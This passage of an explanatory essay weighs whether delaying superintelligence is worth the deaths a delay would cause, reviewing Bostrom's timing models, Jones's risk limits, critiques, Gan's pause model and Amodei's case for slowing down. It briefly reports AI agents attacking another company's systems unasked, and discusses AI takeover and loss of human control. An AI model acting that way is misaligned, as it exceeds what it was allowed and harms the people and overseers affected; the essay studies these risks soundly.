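The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with the risk falling by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Add life twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Add caution | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

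Bostrom concludes that these changes leave the basic result in place, which is fair if safety improves this quickly, but less so if the risk falls by only 1% a year. From a starting risk of 50%, the changes then move the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years, back to launching at once, and then to waiting 4.4 years. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk of extinction, so we don't know which case is closer to reality.

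### Getting there fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once superintelligence exists, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems. He expects the burst because researchers will then be able to test the real system under controlled conditions, and perhaps use it to help with the research, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which lessons will carry over.

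In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now, and its risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% thereafter. He keeps his earlier assumptions about the discount rate, the better life and caution. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. The first stage lowers the risk to about 35% and the second to about 26%, after which progress is too slow to justify waiting longer.

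That would mean launching with a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, a higher risk than in the steady case. The length of the pause also comes almost directly from the assumed stages. Many of the pauses in Bostrom's results last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when he assumes progress slows down. If the third stage lowers the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, the best pause starting from a 50% risk is 4.1 years. The model gives a good reason to pause while safety is improving fast, but we can't use it to predict how long that will last.

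A burst of progress would also be a reason to build the system sooner. Suppose the system will take five years to arrive and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. A risk that starts at 50% would be about 39% on arrival and 20% after a pause of 1.3 years. Bostrom finds that if developers could build the system today, they should do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of 26% rather than 20%.

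With an annual death rate of 2.5%, about 12% of people would die during those five years, so the faster schedule would save more lives even with six extra percentage points of risk. At the actual death rate, about 4% would die, so the slower schedule would save more. Someone could still prefer the faster schedule to reach a better life sooner.

Death rates could also change before the launch. If ordinary medicine had already made people as long-lived as superintelligence would, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. It would then make sense for most people to wait up to 50 years for a much safer launch, because their risk of dying in that time would be no higher than it is over ten years now. He thinks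 death rates are more likely to rise at this stage, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause at a starting risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months.

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards advanced AI, then being ready to slow down before using it at full scale, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He doesn't think his models justify any particular policy by themselves, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

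### Letting tests decide

All of these calculations assume that people know how dangerous the system is, but in Bostrom's last model they don't. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test it each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. A run of failures is strong evidence of danger, but a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone still passes four times out of five, so one pass is only weak evidence of safety.

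The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of fixing a date in advance. If the system is ready now, one that started at 1% risk would launch after 1.4 years on average, and one that started at 99% after 8.9 years. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing adds about 14 months to the average wait and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When the third stage of research goes faster, testing shortens the average wait by two years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both cases, testing makes people only about 3% better off on Bostrom's measure.

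These gains depend on someone being willing to delay the launch if a test fails. If a developer would launch regardless of the results, the tests can help only by informing later research.

### Who should want it sooner?

An 85-year-old has little chance of surviving a ten-year wait for advanced AI, but a healthy 20-year-old will probably survive it. Bostrom infers that the old and the sick should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. People whose lives are hard should also usually want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

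Some moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and he argues that these views favour launching sooner. He reports that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even after allowing for poor countries' younger populations. He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be. The argument depends on the new treatments reaching poor people, and he sets aside which countries would benefit most.

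The conclusion changes if a full life lasts about 70 years and living longer adds little. People who have reached 70 would then have much less to gain, and a failed launch would deprive the young of a full life, so the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view because much of what makes extra years in old age unappealing now is illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they valued their time highly even in poor health.

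People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandson might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

### Jones's limits on acceptable risk

Charles Jones studied whether to use AI at all before he estimated how much to spend on AI safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), he asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth and longer lives. Some of his limits on that risk are much lower than Bostrom's.

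In his first model, each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Both figures are illustrative. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The risk is therefore as bad for each person as losing about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

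How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). When *γ* is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total risk of extinction of one in three. When *γ* is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, at a total risk of 4%. If AI carries a 2% risk each year, they shouldn't use it at all in either case.

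Jones's second model has a single risk, at the moment people adopt AI. It also allows for medical progress. AI either leaves the yearly death rate at 1% or cuts it to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
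|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, and longer life justifies nearly all of the risk that is acceptable. When *γ* is 2, infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than an average American's year today. So for Americans, the doubling in quality that Bostrom considers would have to come mostly from something money can't already buy, such as much better health.

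Most of the gap between Jones and Bostrom comes from how much longer they assume people would live. Jones's baseline in effect discounts future years by 1%. At that rate, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% is worth a 25% risk of extinction, even if nobody gets richer. Replacing Jones's life expectancies of 100 and 200 years with Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 raises the figure to 69%. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but few cures should therefore accept a risk of only a few per cent if *γ* is 2 or more, while someone who expects it to end ageing might accept a very large one.

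The discount rate also affects how much risk is acceptable. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers Jones's acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that with a positive discount rate, fast growth now can outweigh even certain extinction later.

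Jones does not model delay, but he says waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* added the option to pause. An August 2025 correction reported an error in the code that calculates the best pause. In the corrected results, pausing is best in some cases.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk of death is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and might accept less risk.

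On the impersonal view, the main drawback of delay is that something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese (2022) therefore concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower total existential risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks, and to raise it otherwise. If those other risks totalled 0.1% a year and a successful superintelligence would remove them, applying Bostrom's rule to humanity's survival would mean waiting about 38 years in the main example, until the risk from AI was just under 1%.

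## Do those calculations settle whether AI should be slowed?

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. According to a footnote, this figure can also stand for the share of the population that dies, which invites an objection. In the first case, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives another 1,400 years. In the second, a lottery picks the 3% of people who live another 1,400 years, and everyone else dies. Almost anyone would call the lottery mass murder, but it passes the model's test just as the first case does, because each person still has a 3% chance of 1,400 more years, worth 42 expected years against the 40 they would otherwise have.

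Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should also think the gamble is worse than the lottery, because the lottery leaves about 246 million survivors who could have descendants. If the lottery is monstrous, it is hard to see how the gamble could be acceptable. The same comparison works at lower risks, such as the 19% risk at the best launch date in Bostrom's main example, where the matching lottery would kill about a fifth of the people then alive.

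One reply is that running the lottery means deliberately killing people, while allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead does not. Another is that the lottery's winners live for centuries because the rest died, and many people object to such inequality even when everyone had the same chance beforehand. These replies explain why the lottery seems so much worse, but they don't make a 97% risk acceptable. The formula shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and someone can accept that result without thinking life expectancy should decide whether to launch.

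### Life extension by other means

Bostrom assumes that ordinary medicine never makes a radical breakthrough when he calculates that people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence. DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is much discussed, objects that Bostrom never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough in the next 20, 30 or 40 years. Bostrom does calculate how a large fall in death rates would change the best pause, but he doesn't estimate how likely that fall is.

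This matters a great deal when the choice is between launching now and never launching. If ordinary medicine has a 10% chance of giving people alive today the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence rises from 40 years to 176, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 87%. If the chance is 50%, it falls to 49%.

The omission matters less for a short pause. Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. He thinks a breakthrough is more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. If he is right, new treatments would hardly change the number of deaths during a pause of a year or two.

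DaystarEld also complains that the paper ignores cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If cryonics worked, someone who died and was frozen during a pause might lose very little. But nobody knows whether it will work, and very few people arrange it.

### What people want besides longer lives

When he posted the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom warned readers that it left out important factors. He had also planned to analyse the impersonal view, but left that for future work that "might never get done". He examines one perspective at a time because the whole problem is too complex for a single paper.

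In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of arguing for a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. If critics attack the paper as reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the other analysis for a future that may not come.

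Philosophers often study one moral view at a time, and Bostrom's 2003 paper did the same for the impersonal view. Häggström also exaggerates when he describes the new paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead, since many of its examples support waiting several years. His complaint is stronger against the paper's closing advice to move quickly towards advanced AI, because this is practical advice based on calculations that leave out what many people care about.

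Häggström argues that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He says the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, though he cites no survey. Even a moderate concern for humanity's future also lowers the cut in risk needed to justify a delay. Someone who thinks extinction is eight times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, instead of 0.8.

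Defenders of the narrow view cite falling birth rates and the fact that people spend far more on their own health than on preventing extinction. Their opponents reply that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, which would be pointless if nobody cared about later generations. Neither observation gives us a reliable weight to put on later generations in the calculation.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. A defender of speed could reply that people who would die during a delay haven't consented to the delay either. That is a reason to include them in the vote, but it doesn't justify letting a few companies decide for everybody.

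### The 680 million estimate

According to one estimate from the debate among effective altruists, a ten-year pause would lose 680 million lives, or 8.3% of the world's population. The estimate assumes that an average of 68 million people would die each year, with yearly deaths expected to rise from 63 million now to about 74 million in 2035, and that advanced AI would have prevented all of these deaths from the first day. If the pause lowered the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would save an expected 82 million people alive today, about an eighth of the number lost.

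The multiplication is correct, but cures would take time to develop and distribute. That time would change when the extra deaths happen much more than how many there are, because a ten-year pause moves the whole timetable back by ten years. If cures took five years, about 340 million of the extra deaths would happen during the pause and about 340 million in the five years after it.

The share of deaths that AI would ever prevent makes a much larger difference. The table gives the number of lives lost in a pause and, in brackets, how much the pause would have to reduce extinction risk to save that many lives.

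| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Ten-year pause | Two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| All | 680 million (8.3 points) | 126 million (1.5 points) |
| Half | 340 million (4.1 points) | 63 million (0.8 points) |
| A tenth | 68 million (0.8 points) | 13 million (0.2 points) |

A two-year pause that lowers existential risk by one percentage point would lose more lives than it saves if AI would prevent every death, but not if AI would prevent half. A ten-year pause with the same effect would save more lives than it loses only if AI would prevent fewer than about one death in eight.

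The estimate also counts a death in old age the same as a death in a catastrophe that kills everyone. That is reasonable if AI would give an 85-year-old centuries of healthy life. If it would give each of the 680 million people only ten more years, they would lose 6.8 billion years of life because of the pause. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 3.3 billion years, at 40 years per person. The loss would then be about twice the gain, instead of eight times.

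### Would a pause harm patients?

Opponents of a pause often say that it would harm the sick. Suppose a government stops AI companies from developing a cure for cancer until after a cancer patient has died. Opponents compare the government to a gunman who keeps a surgeon from operating, because the gunman causes the patient's death rather than merely withholding a benefit.

Others reply that the patient has only missed a benefit. A factory that releases a carcinogen harms the people who get cancer from it, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure doesn't harm the people it would have saved. Neither does an agency that rejects the scientist's grant application. Forcing the scientist to retire would wrong the scientist, but future patients had no right to the discovery. On this view, the disease kills the patient, and people who support a pause don't need the special justification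 we demand from someone who does harm.

The surgeon's patient differs from someone hoping for a cure that superintelligence might find, because the operation already exists and the surgeon was about to perform it. A closer comparison is a regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until trials show it is safe. Some patients die waiting. Few people would say the regulator killed them, but a good regulator still counts those deaths when deciding how long the trials should last.

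Even if deaths from delay count as a harm, that would not settle the matter in favour of speed. If the constraint against harm applies to a government that delays a cure, it surely also applies to a company whose product might kill everyone. Unruh's test counts more clearly against the company, because launching the product exposes healthy people to a new danger.

### If AI replaced humanity

Longtermists usually defend delay with Bostrom's 2003 argument that even a small cut in extinction risk is worth a very long wait. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thinks the argument doesn't fit AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life behind, but an AI that killed humanity or took control from it could go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy. If its members were sentient, a utilitarian should value their lives as much as human ones. *Why I reject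 the longtermist argument against accelerating* also gives this as its most important objection to Bostrom's argument.

Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which impartial utilitarians are supposed to reject. He still thinks extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. But those people would also gain from earlier cures, so in his view the choice depends on the effects on people alive now. On that basis, he thinks faster development is the practical choice for someone who puts extinction risk below about 15%.

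However, the case for delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is. If a year's delay would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, it would save more than twice as many people alive today as would die because of it.

One reply to his main argument is that AIs may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would have no value to a utilitarian. Barnett accepts that this would justify delay but says supporters of delay seldom make this argument. Many effective altruists in fact believe consciousness depends on the computation a system performs, not on what it is made of.

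Another reply is that AIs would want different things than humans do, so a future under their control would contain less of what humans consider good. Barnett asks whose values "human values" are, given how much people disagree. He also says that AIs might do better than humans by utilitarian standards, and that nobody has shown they would do worse. Some of his opponents accept that they value humanity's survival for its own sake.

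Barnett can bring the question back to present lives only if the human and AI futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. Doubt about whether a human future would be better is not enough. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth 90% as much as a human one, and 10^14 future lives are at stake, the difference is equivalent to 10^13 lives, more than a thousand times the present population. Barnett says we know too little to favour either future, but that is hard to believe when the AI has just killed eight billion sentient beings to get its way. Safety research might also give AIs better values, which would be a reason for delay even for a utilitarian who didn't mind if they eventually replaced us.

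### How much safety would a delay buy?

The most important unknown in comparing lives lost with lives saved is how much risk a given delay would remove. Gan (2026) models this problem in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and researching safety. Operating a powerful system creates some danger every month. Training a stronger one creates additional danger, which depends on how far the laboratory advances, not how fast. Slowing down therefore prolongs the danger from the existing system without reducing the danger from the advance, unless the laboratory learns something useful in the meantime.

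Gan takes most of the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the worked example, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower this chance to 40%. That implies each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, a rate nobody has measured. The table applies Gan's equations to other starting risks and to research that is a tenth as productive.

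| Risk at full speed | After a 12-month pause | If research is a tenth as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 72% |
| 25% | 10% | 23% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 4.6% |

A year's delay would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.8% of the people now alive. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, the pause saves more present lives than it loses in every case except the last, where it lowers the risk by only 0.4 percentage points. So a person can favour a year's pause if they think either that the danger is high or that research is fast. The case for it fails when the danger is low and research is slow, or when losing control would leave most people alive.

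Current proposals for slowing AI tend to set a limit on the danger in any month, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per company, and a limit on the delay, so that a rival country can't overtake. Gan shows that a government may be unable to meet both limits. In the main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. That takes 17 months even if all computing power is devoted to safety, and the laboratory has 30 months if a rival needs a year to catch up. But if research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

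Under one policy, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original schedule a year late, with the spare computing power going to safety. This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If some of those customers would have been medical researchers, part of the loss would fall on patients.

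### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, which would postpone the benefits he describes.

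Amodei gives two reasons. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, largely because AI systems now help to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, that summer, though nobody had asked them to. The economic damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

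He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current systems, and that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gained "an extra year or two" for safety research.

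That claim is about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Amodei doesn't say how far the risk would fall or how many patients would die in the meantime. If AI would otherwise prevent every death, the risk of extinction would have to fall by at least 1.5 percentage points for a two-year delay to save as many people alive today as would die because of it. His phrase "greatly reduce" suggests he expects a larger drop, though he is writing about several kinds of disaster, not only extinction.

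Amodei's proposal is also milder than the pauses in the models. Companies would keep training new systems, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators check the work. Anthropic has committed to giving such evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Häggström had criticised an earlier essay of Amodei's for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option, and worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei. The September essay moves away from that position.

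### How a pause could go wrong

In the models, a delay causes deaths only by postponing cures. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early and achieved nothing, people might refuse another one later, when it would help. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or to military laboratories if the rules exempted national security. Computer hardware would keep improving during a ban on training, so AI might advance suddenly once the ban ended. Enforcing the ban could also require a powerful system of control, which might outlast the danger.

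These risks depend on who carries out the pause. Bostrom most favours the leading company using its lead for extra safety work, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says the leaders are at most a few months ahead, much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. One or more governments could impose a longer pause, but it would be more likely to be badly designed or never end. As a middle course, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

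A temporary pause could also become permanent through repeated postponement. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the right time to launch is when the risk has fallen to a certain level, so someone who repeats the calculation every year keeps getting the same date. Real decision-makers may be less consistent, and Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting off the cold water. He adds that if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single international body with wide discretion over timing would have no competitor to force a decision.

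## Is the conflict real, or can the same work serve both aims?

If delaying AI postpones cures, people will die who could have been saved, whatever else the delay achieves. Many other measures against existential risk don't inherently cause such deaths. A factory that could make a vaccine against an engineered plague could also make one against ordinary influenza. Some people conclude from cases like this that nobody has to choose between protecting the future and helping people now. Others reach that conclusion because they think present harms make a catastrophe more likely, or because people can worry about extinction without worrying any less about today's problems.

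### Sewage tests and bunkers

Pandemic preparedness is the most convincing example of work that serves both aims. A laboratory that tests sewage for new pathogens can detect one whether it arose naturally or was released deliberately. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would pay for themselves if they prevented one in five pandemics as bad as COVID-19. The American government could adopt them without giving any weight to extinction, and later generations would get the extra protection at no additional cost.

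Pandemic measures look less promising to a donor who compares lives saved per dollar. Suppose a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 would kill 20 million people worldwide. Lowering its yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% saves an expected 40,000 lives a year. The measures cost about $30 billion a year, so each life saved costs about $750,000, or 150 times as much as with bed nets. Spending the $100 million fund on these measures would save about 130 people, compared with 20,000 if it were spent on bed nets.

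Preparedness might also save people alive now from a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If the risk of such a pandemic this century is 3%, as Toby Ord estimates, each present life saved this way costs about $100,000, so spending $100 million would save about 1,000 more people in expectation. If the risk is one in 22,000, as Greaves and MacAskill estimated, the same spending would save one or two.

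At the other extreme is a sealed refuge deep underground, which helps no one in an ordinary epidemic and in a catastrophe saves only the people inside. Multiplying *p* by 8.2 billion to count the present lives saved assumes that whatever prevents extinction also saves everyone now alive, so the calculation doesn't work for a refuge, which saves almost none of them.

Suppose a refuge for 5,000 people would lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. It would save an expected 0.005 present lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, AI safety work lowers the probability by the same amount but saves an expected 8,200 present lives. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would value the two equally.

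| Use of $100 million | Present lives saved | Future lives added, if 10^14 are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 20,000 | Not estimated |
| Pandemic preparedness, at a 3% risk | 1,100 | 12 million |
| AI safety, at a 0.1% risk | 8,200 | 100 million |
| Refuge for 5,000 people | 0.005 | 100 million |

The table shows how a measure can serve both aims and still be a poor way of serving either. If half the money buys half the benefit, a fund that split its $100 million evenly between nets and the refuge would save 10,000 people now and add 50 million future lives. Preparedness does worse on both counts, although it is the only one of the three that people would describe as serving both aims. The refuge's effect is invented, so these figures are not evidence for or against building one.

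### Why the best options differ

Gregory Lewis, in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), gives a general reason to expect this. He imagines Oliver arguing that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote that too. Eleanor should suspect that he recommends the opera because he likes it.

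Lewis imagines plotting every option on a graph, with its value for one aim on the horizontal axis and its value for the other on the vertical axis. If the two values are loosely correlated, the points form a fat ellipse. Options that do well for one aim then tend to do well for the other, but the best option for one is seldom also the best for the other.

The best option for one aim may not be the best for the other, and one cause is specialisation. People who run fast can usually throw far as well, but elite runners train in ways that do little for throwing. The other cause is chance. Only one option is the best for the first aim, but many are nearly as good, and one of those probably has more of whatever else the second aim requires. In tennis, for example, a fast serve helps, but the fastest servers aren't the best players.

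Work chosen for one aim may do little for the other. GiveWell picked bed nets from many health programmes because they save lives cheaply now, and nobody picked them for their effect on extinction. The features that would let a refuge restart civilisation, such as isolation and years of stored food, are useless to a child with malaria.

Lewis accepts that one option can be best for both aims. This is less surprising when there are few options, when the two aims are closely related, or when a few options are far better than the rest. AI safety could be one of those far better options. If the risk from AI is 10%, the first billion dollars of safety work would save people alive now for about $120 each, so it would be a better choice than bed nets even for a donor who ignored the future. This convergence is easy to explain, because the same event would kill the present population and prevent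 all later ones. But it depends on a disputed estimate of the risk, and someone who already works on AI safety has a motive to believe the higher figure.

Most of Lewis's own examples involve the opposite claim, that work on present-day problems is also best for the far future. He describes people who come to accept that the far future matters overwhelmingly but still conclude that global poverty charities are the best choice, because their benefits are well proven and probably spread to later generations. He thinks such people tend to stop the inquiry too soon. Only the benefits to people now are well proven, and the benefits to people in the far future are as speculative as those of any other work. Lewis admits that he used to make this argument himself, and that he couldn't think of good examples among people who work on the far future, which he suggests may be due to his own bias. Scott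 Alexander's claim that caring about future people rarely changes what anyone should do is a plausible example.

Oliver could be biased and still be right. One serious defence of convergence rests on how little anyone knows about what would end civilisation. A novice trying to keep a sapling alive would protect it from every severe shock, because they couldn't tell which shocks would stunt it permanently. Similarly, preventing disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people might be a sensible substitute for preventing extinction directly. Lewis allows in a note that a substitute measure can be better than a direct estimate if the direct estimate is bad enough, and estimates of *p* may well be that bad.

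The sapling argument supports only some present-day work, though. It is a reason to prevent shocks such as great wars, famines and pandemics. Malaria kills many children every year without threatening to bring down civilisation, so a donor who reasoned this way would still move money away from bed nets.

Lewis still thinks the best project for one aim will often be fairly good for another, even if it isn't the best, so people who work on different problems should usually approve of each other's work. They can also share practical knowledge, such as how to give money tax-efficiently. Strong longtermism is compatible with this overlap. Greaves and MacAskill claim that every option close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future, but such an option could still save thousands of people now.

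### Present harms as causes of catastrophe

Another argument against the conflict is that reducing present harm also reduces existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make this argument about AI systems much weaker than superintelligence in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). They use Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor, which is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens humanity's response to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead the countries involved to build or use weapons they would otherwise have avoided.

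They propose several ways in which existing AI could have this effect:

- Competition over AI makes rival states more hostile, which raises the chance of nuclear or biological war. It also diverts money from other dangers and rewards developers who skimp on safety.
- Social media algorithms spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions. Governments then find it harder to pass laws, and the public is less likely to cooperate in a pandemic or to support action on climate change.
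- Surveillance systems help governments to control their citizens, and might one day let a repressive regime last indefinitely.
- Large technology companies gain enough power to obstruct regulation. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
- Malicious users apply AI to designing pathogens or running disinformation campaigns.
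- Training large models adds to greenhouse gas emissions.

The evidence is much better for the early steps in these chains than for the last. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Steven Feldstein's finding that AI surveillance was spreading faster, and to more countries, than experts commonly thought. They also cite the Russian organisation that used Facebook's algorithm in 2016 to gather like-minded users and prepare them for disinformation. The middle steps have some support too, since false claims about vaccines circulated widely during the COVID-19 pandemic. There is no comparable evidence for the last step, in which a badly handled disaster becomes a permanent one.

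Their paper sets out a position and doesn't estimate any of the risks. From a diagram of the causal links, they tentatively infer that AI's effect on relations between states matters most, because those relations affect five of their six sources of existential risk. Surveillance affects only one. They call such comparisons "speculative at best", since counting links doesn't measure how strong they are.

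That gap makes it impossible to say whether the fund should pay for this kind of work. Suppose misinformation accounts for a tenth of a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and $100 million would remove a thousandth of all misinformation. The fund would then lower the risk by three in a million, which is slightly better than buying nets even if only present people count. If misinformation instead accounts for a hundredth of the risk, the fund would save about an eighth as many present people as nets would, and nobody has evidence that favours either fraction.

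Even a strong version of the argument would only partly reconcile the two aims. It gives longtermists a reason to care about arms races and misinformation, but the diagram has no path to the end of civilisation from a biased hiring algorithm or from malaria. People who care about present harms for their own sake might put surveillance near the top of their list, while the diagram seems to put it near the bottom. The two groups would work in the same field but still disagree about which project to fund first.

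Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also note that COVID-19 may have drawn attention away from slower dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. This is the opposite of the usual complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If an urgent present harm can crowd out a long-term one, the reverse may also happen.

### The charge of distraction

Many critics in 2023 thought the conflict was real. In March, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Nature* responded with an editorial, quoted and discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, telling people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when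 AI poses risks today".

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) summarises the criticisms that people working on bias, discrimination and the treatment of workers made of those working on extinction. The critics thought the extinction camp was attracting money and talented students as well as newspaper coverage, placing sympathisers in influential jobs and shaping how governments responded. They also thought talk of extinction helped AI companies recruit staff and raise investment by making their products sound immensely powerful.

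*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) explains why it isn't obvious whether one cause takes attention from another. If the total attention people give to the social effects of AI is fixed, every headline about extinction leaves less for bias. But the headline might also persuade people that AI in general deserves more scrutiny, and some of the extra attention could reach people who study bias. Häggström, who says his own work is mostly on the safety side, considers this factual question unanswered.

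Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individual opinion in three online survey experiments in 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

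Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how great their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
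|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, out of 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
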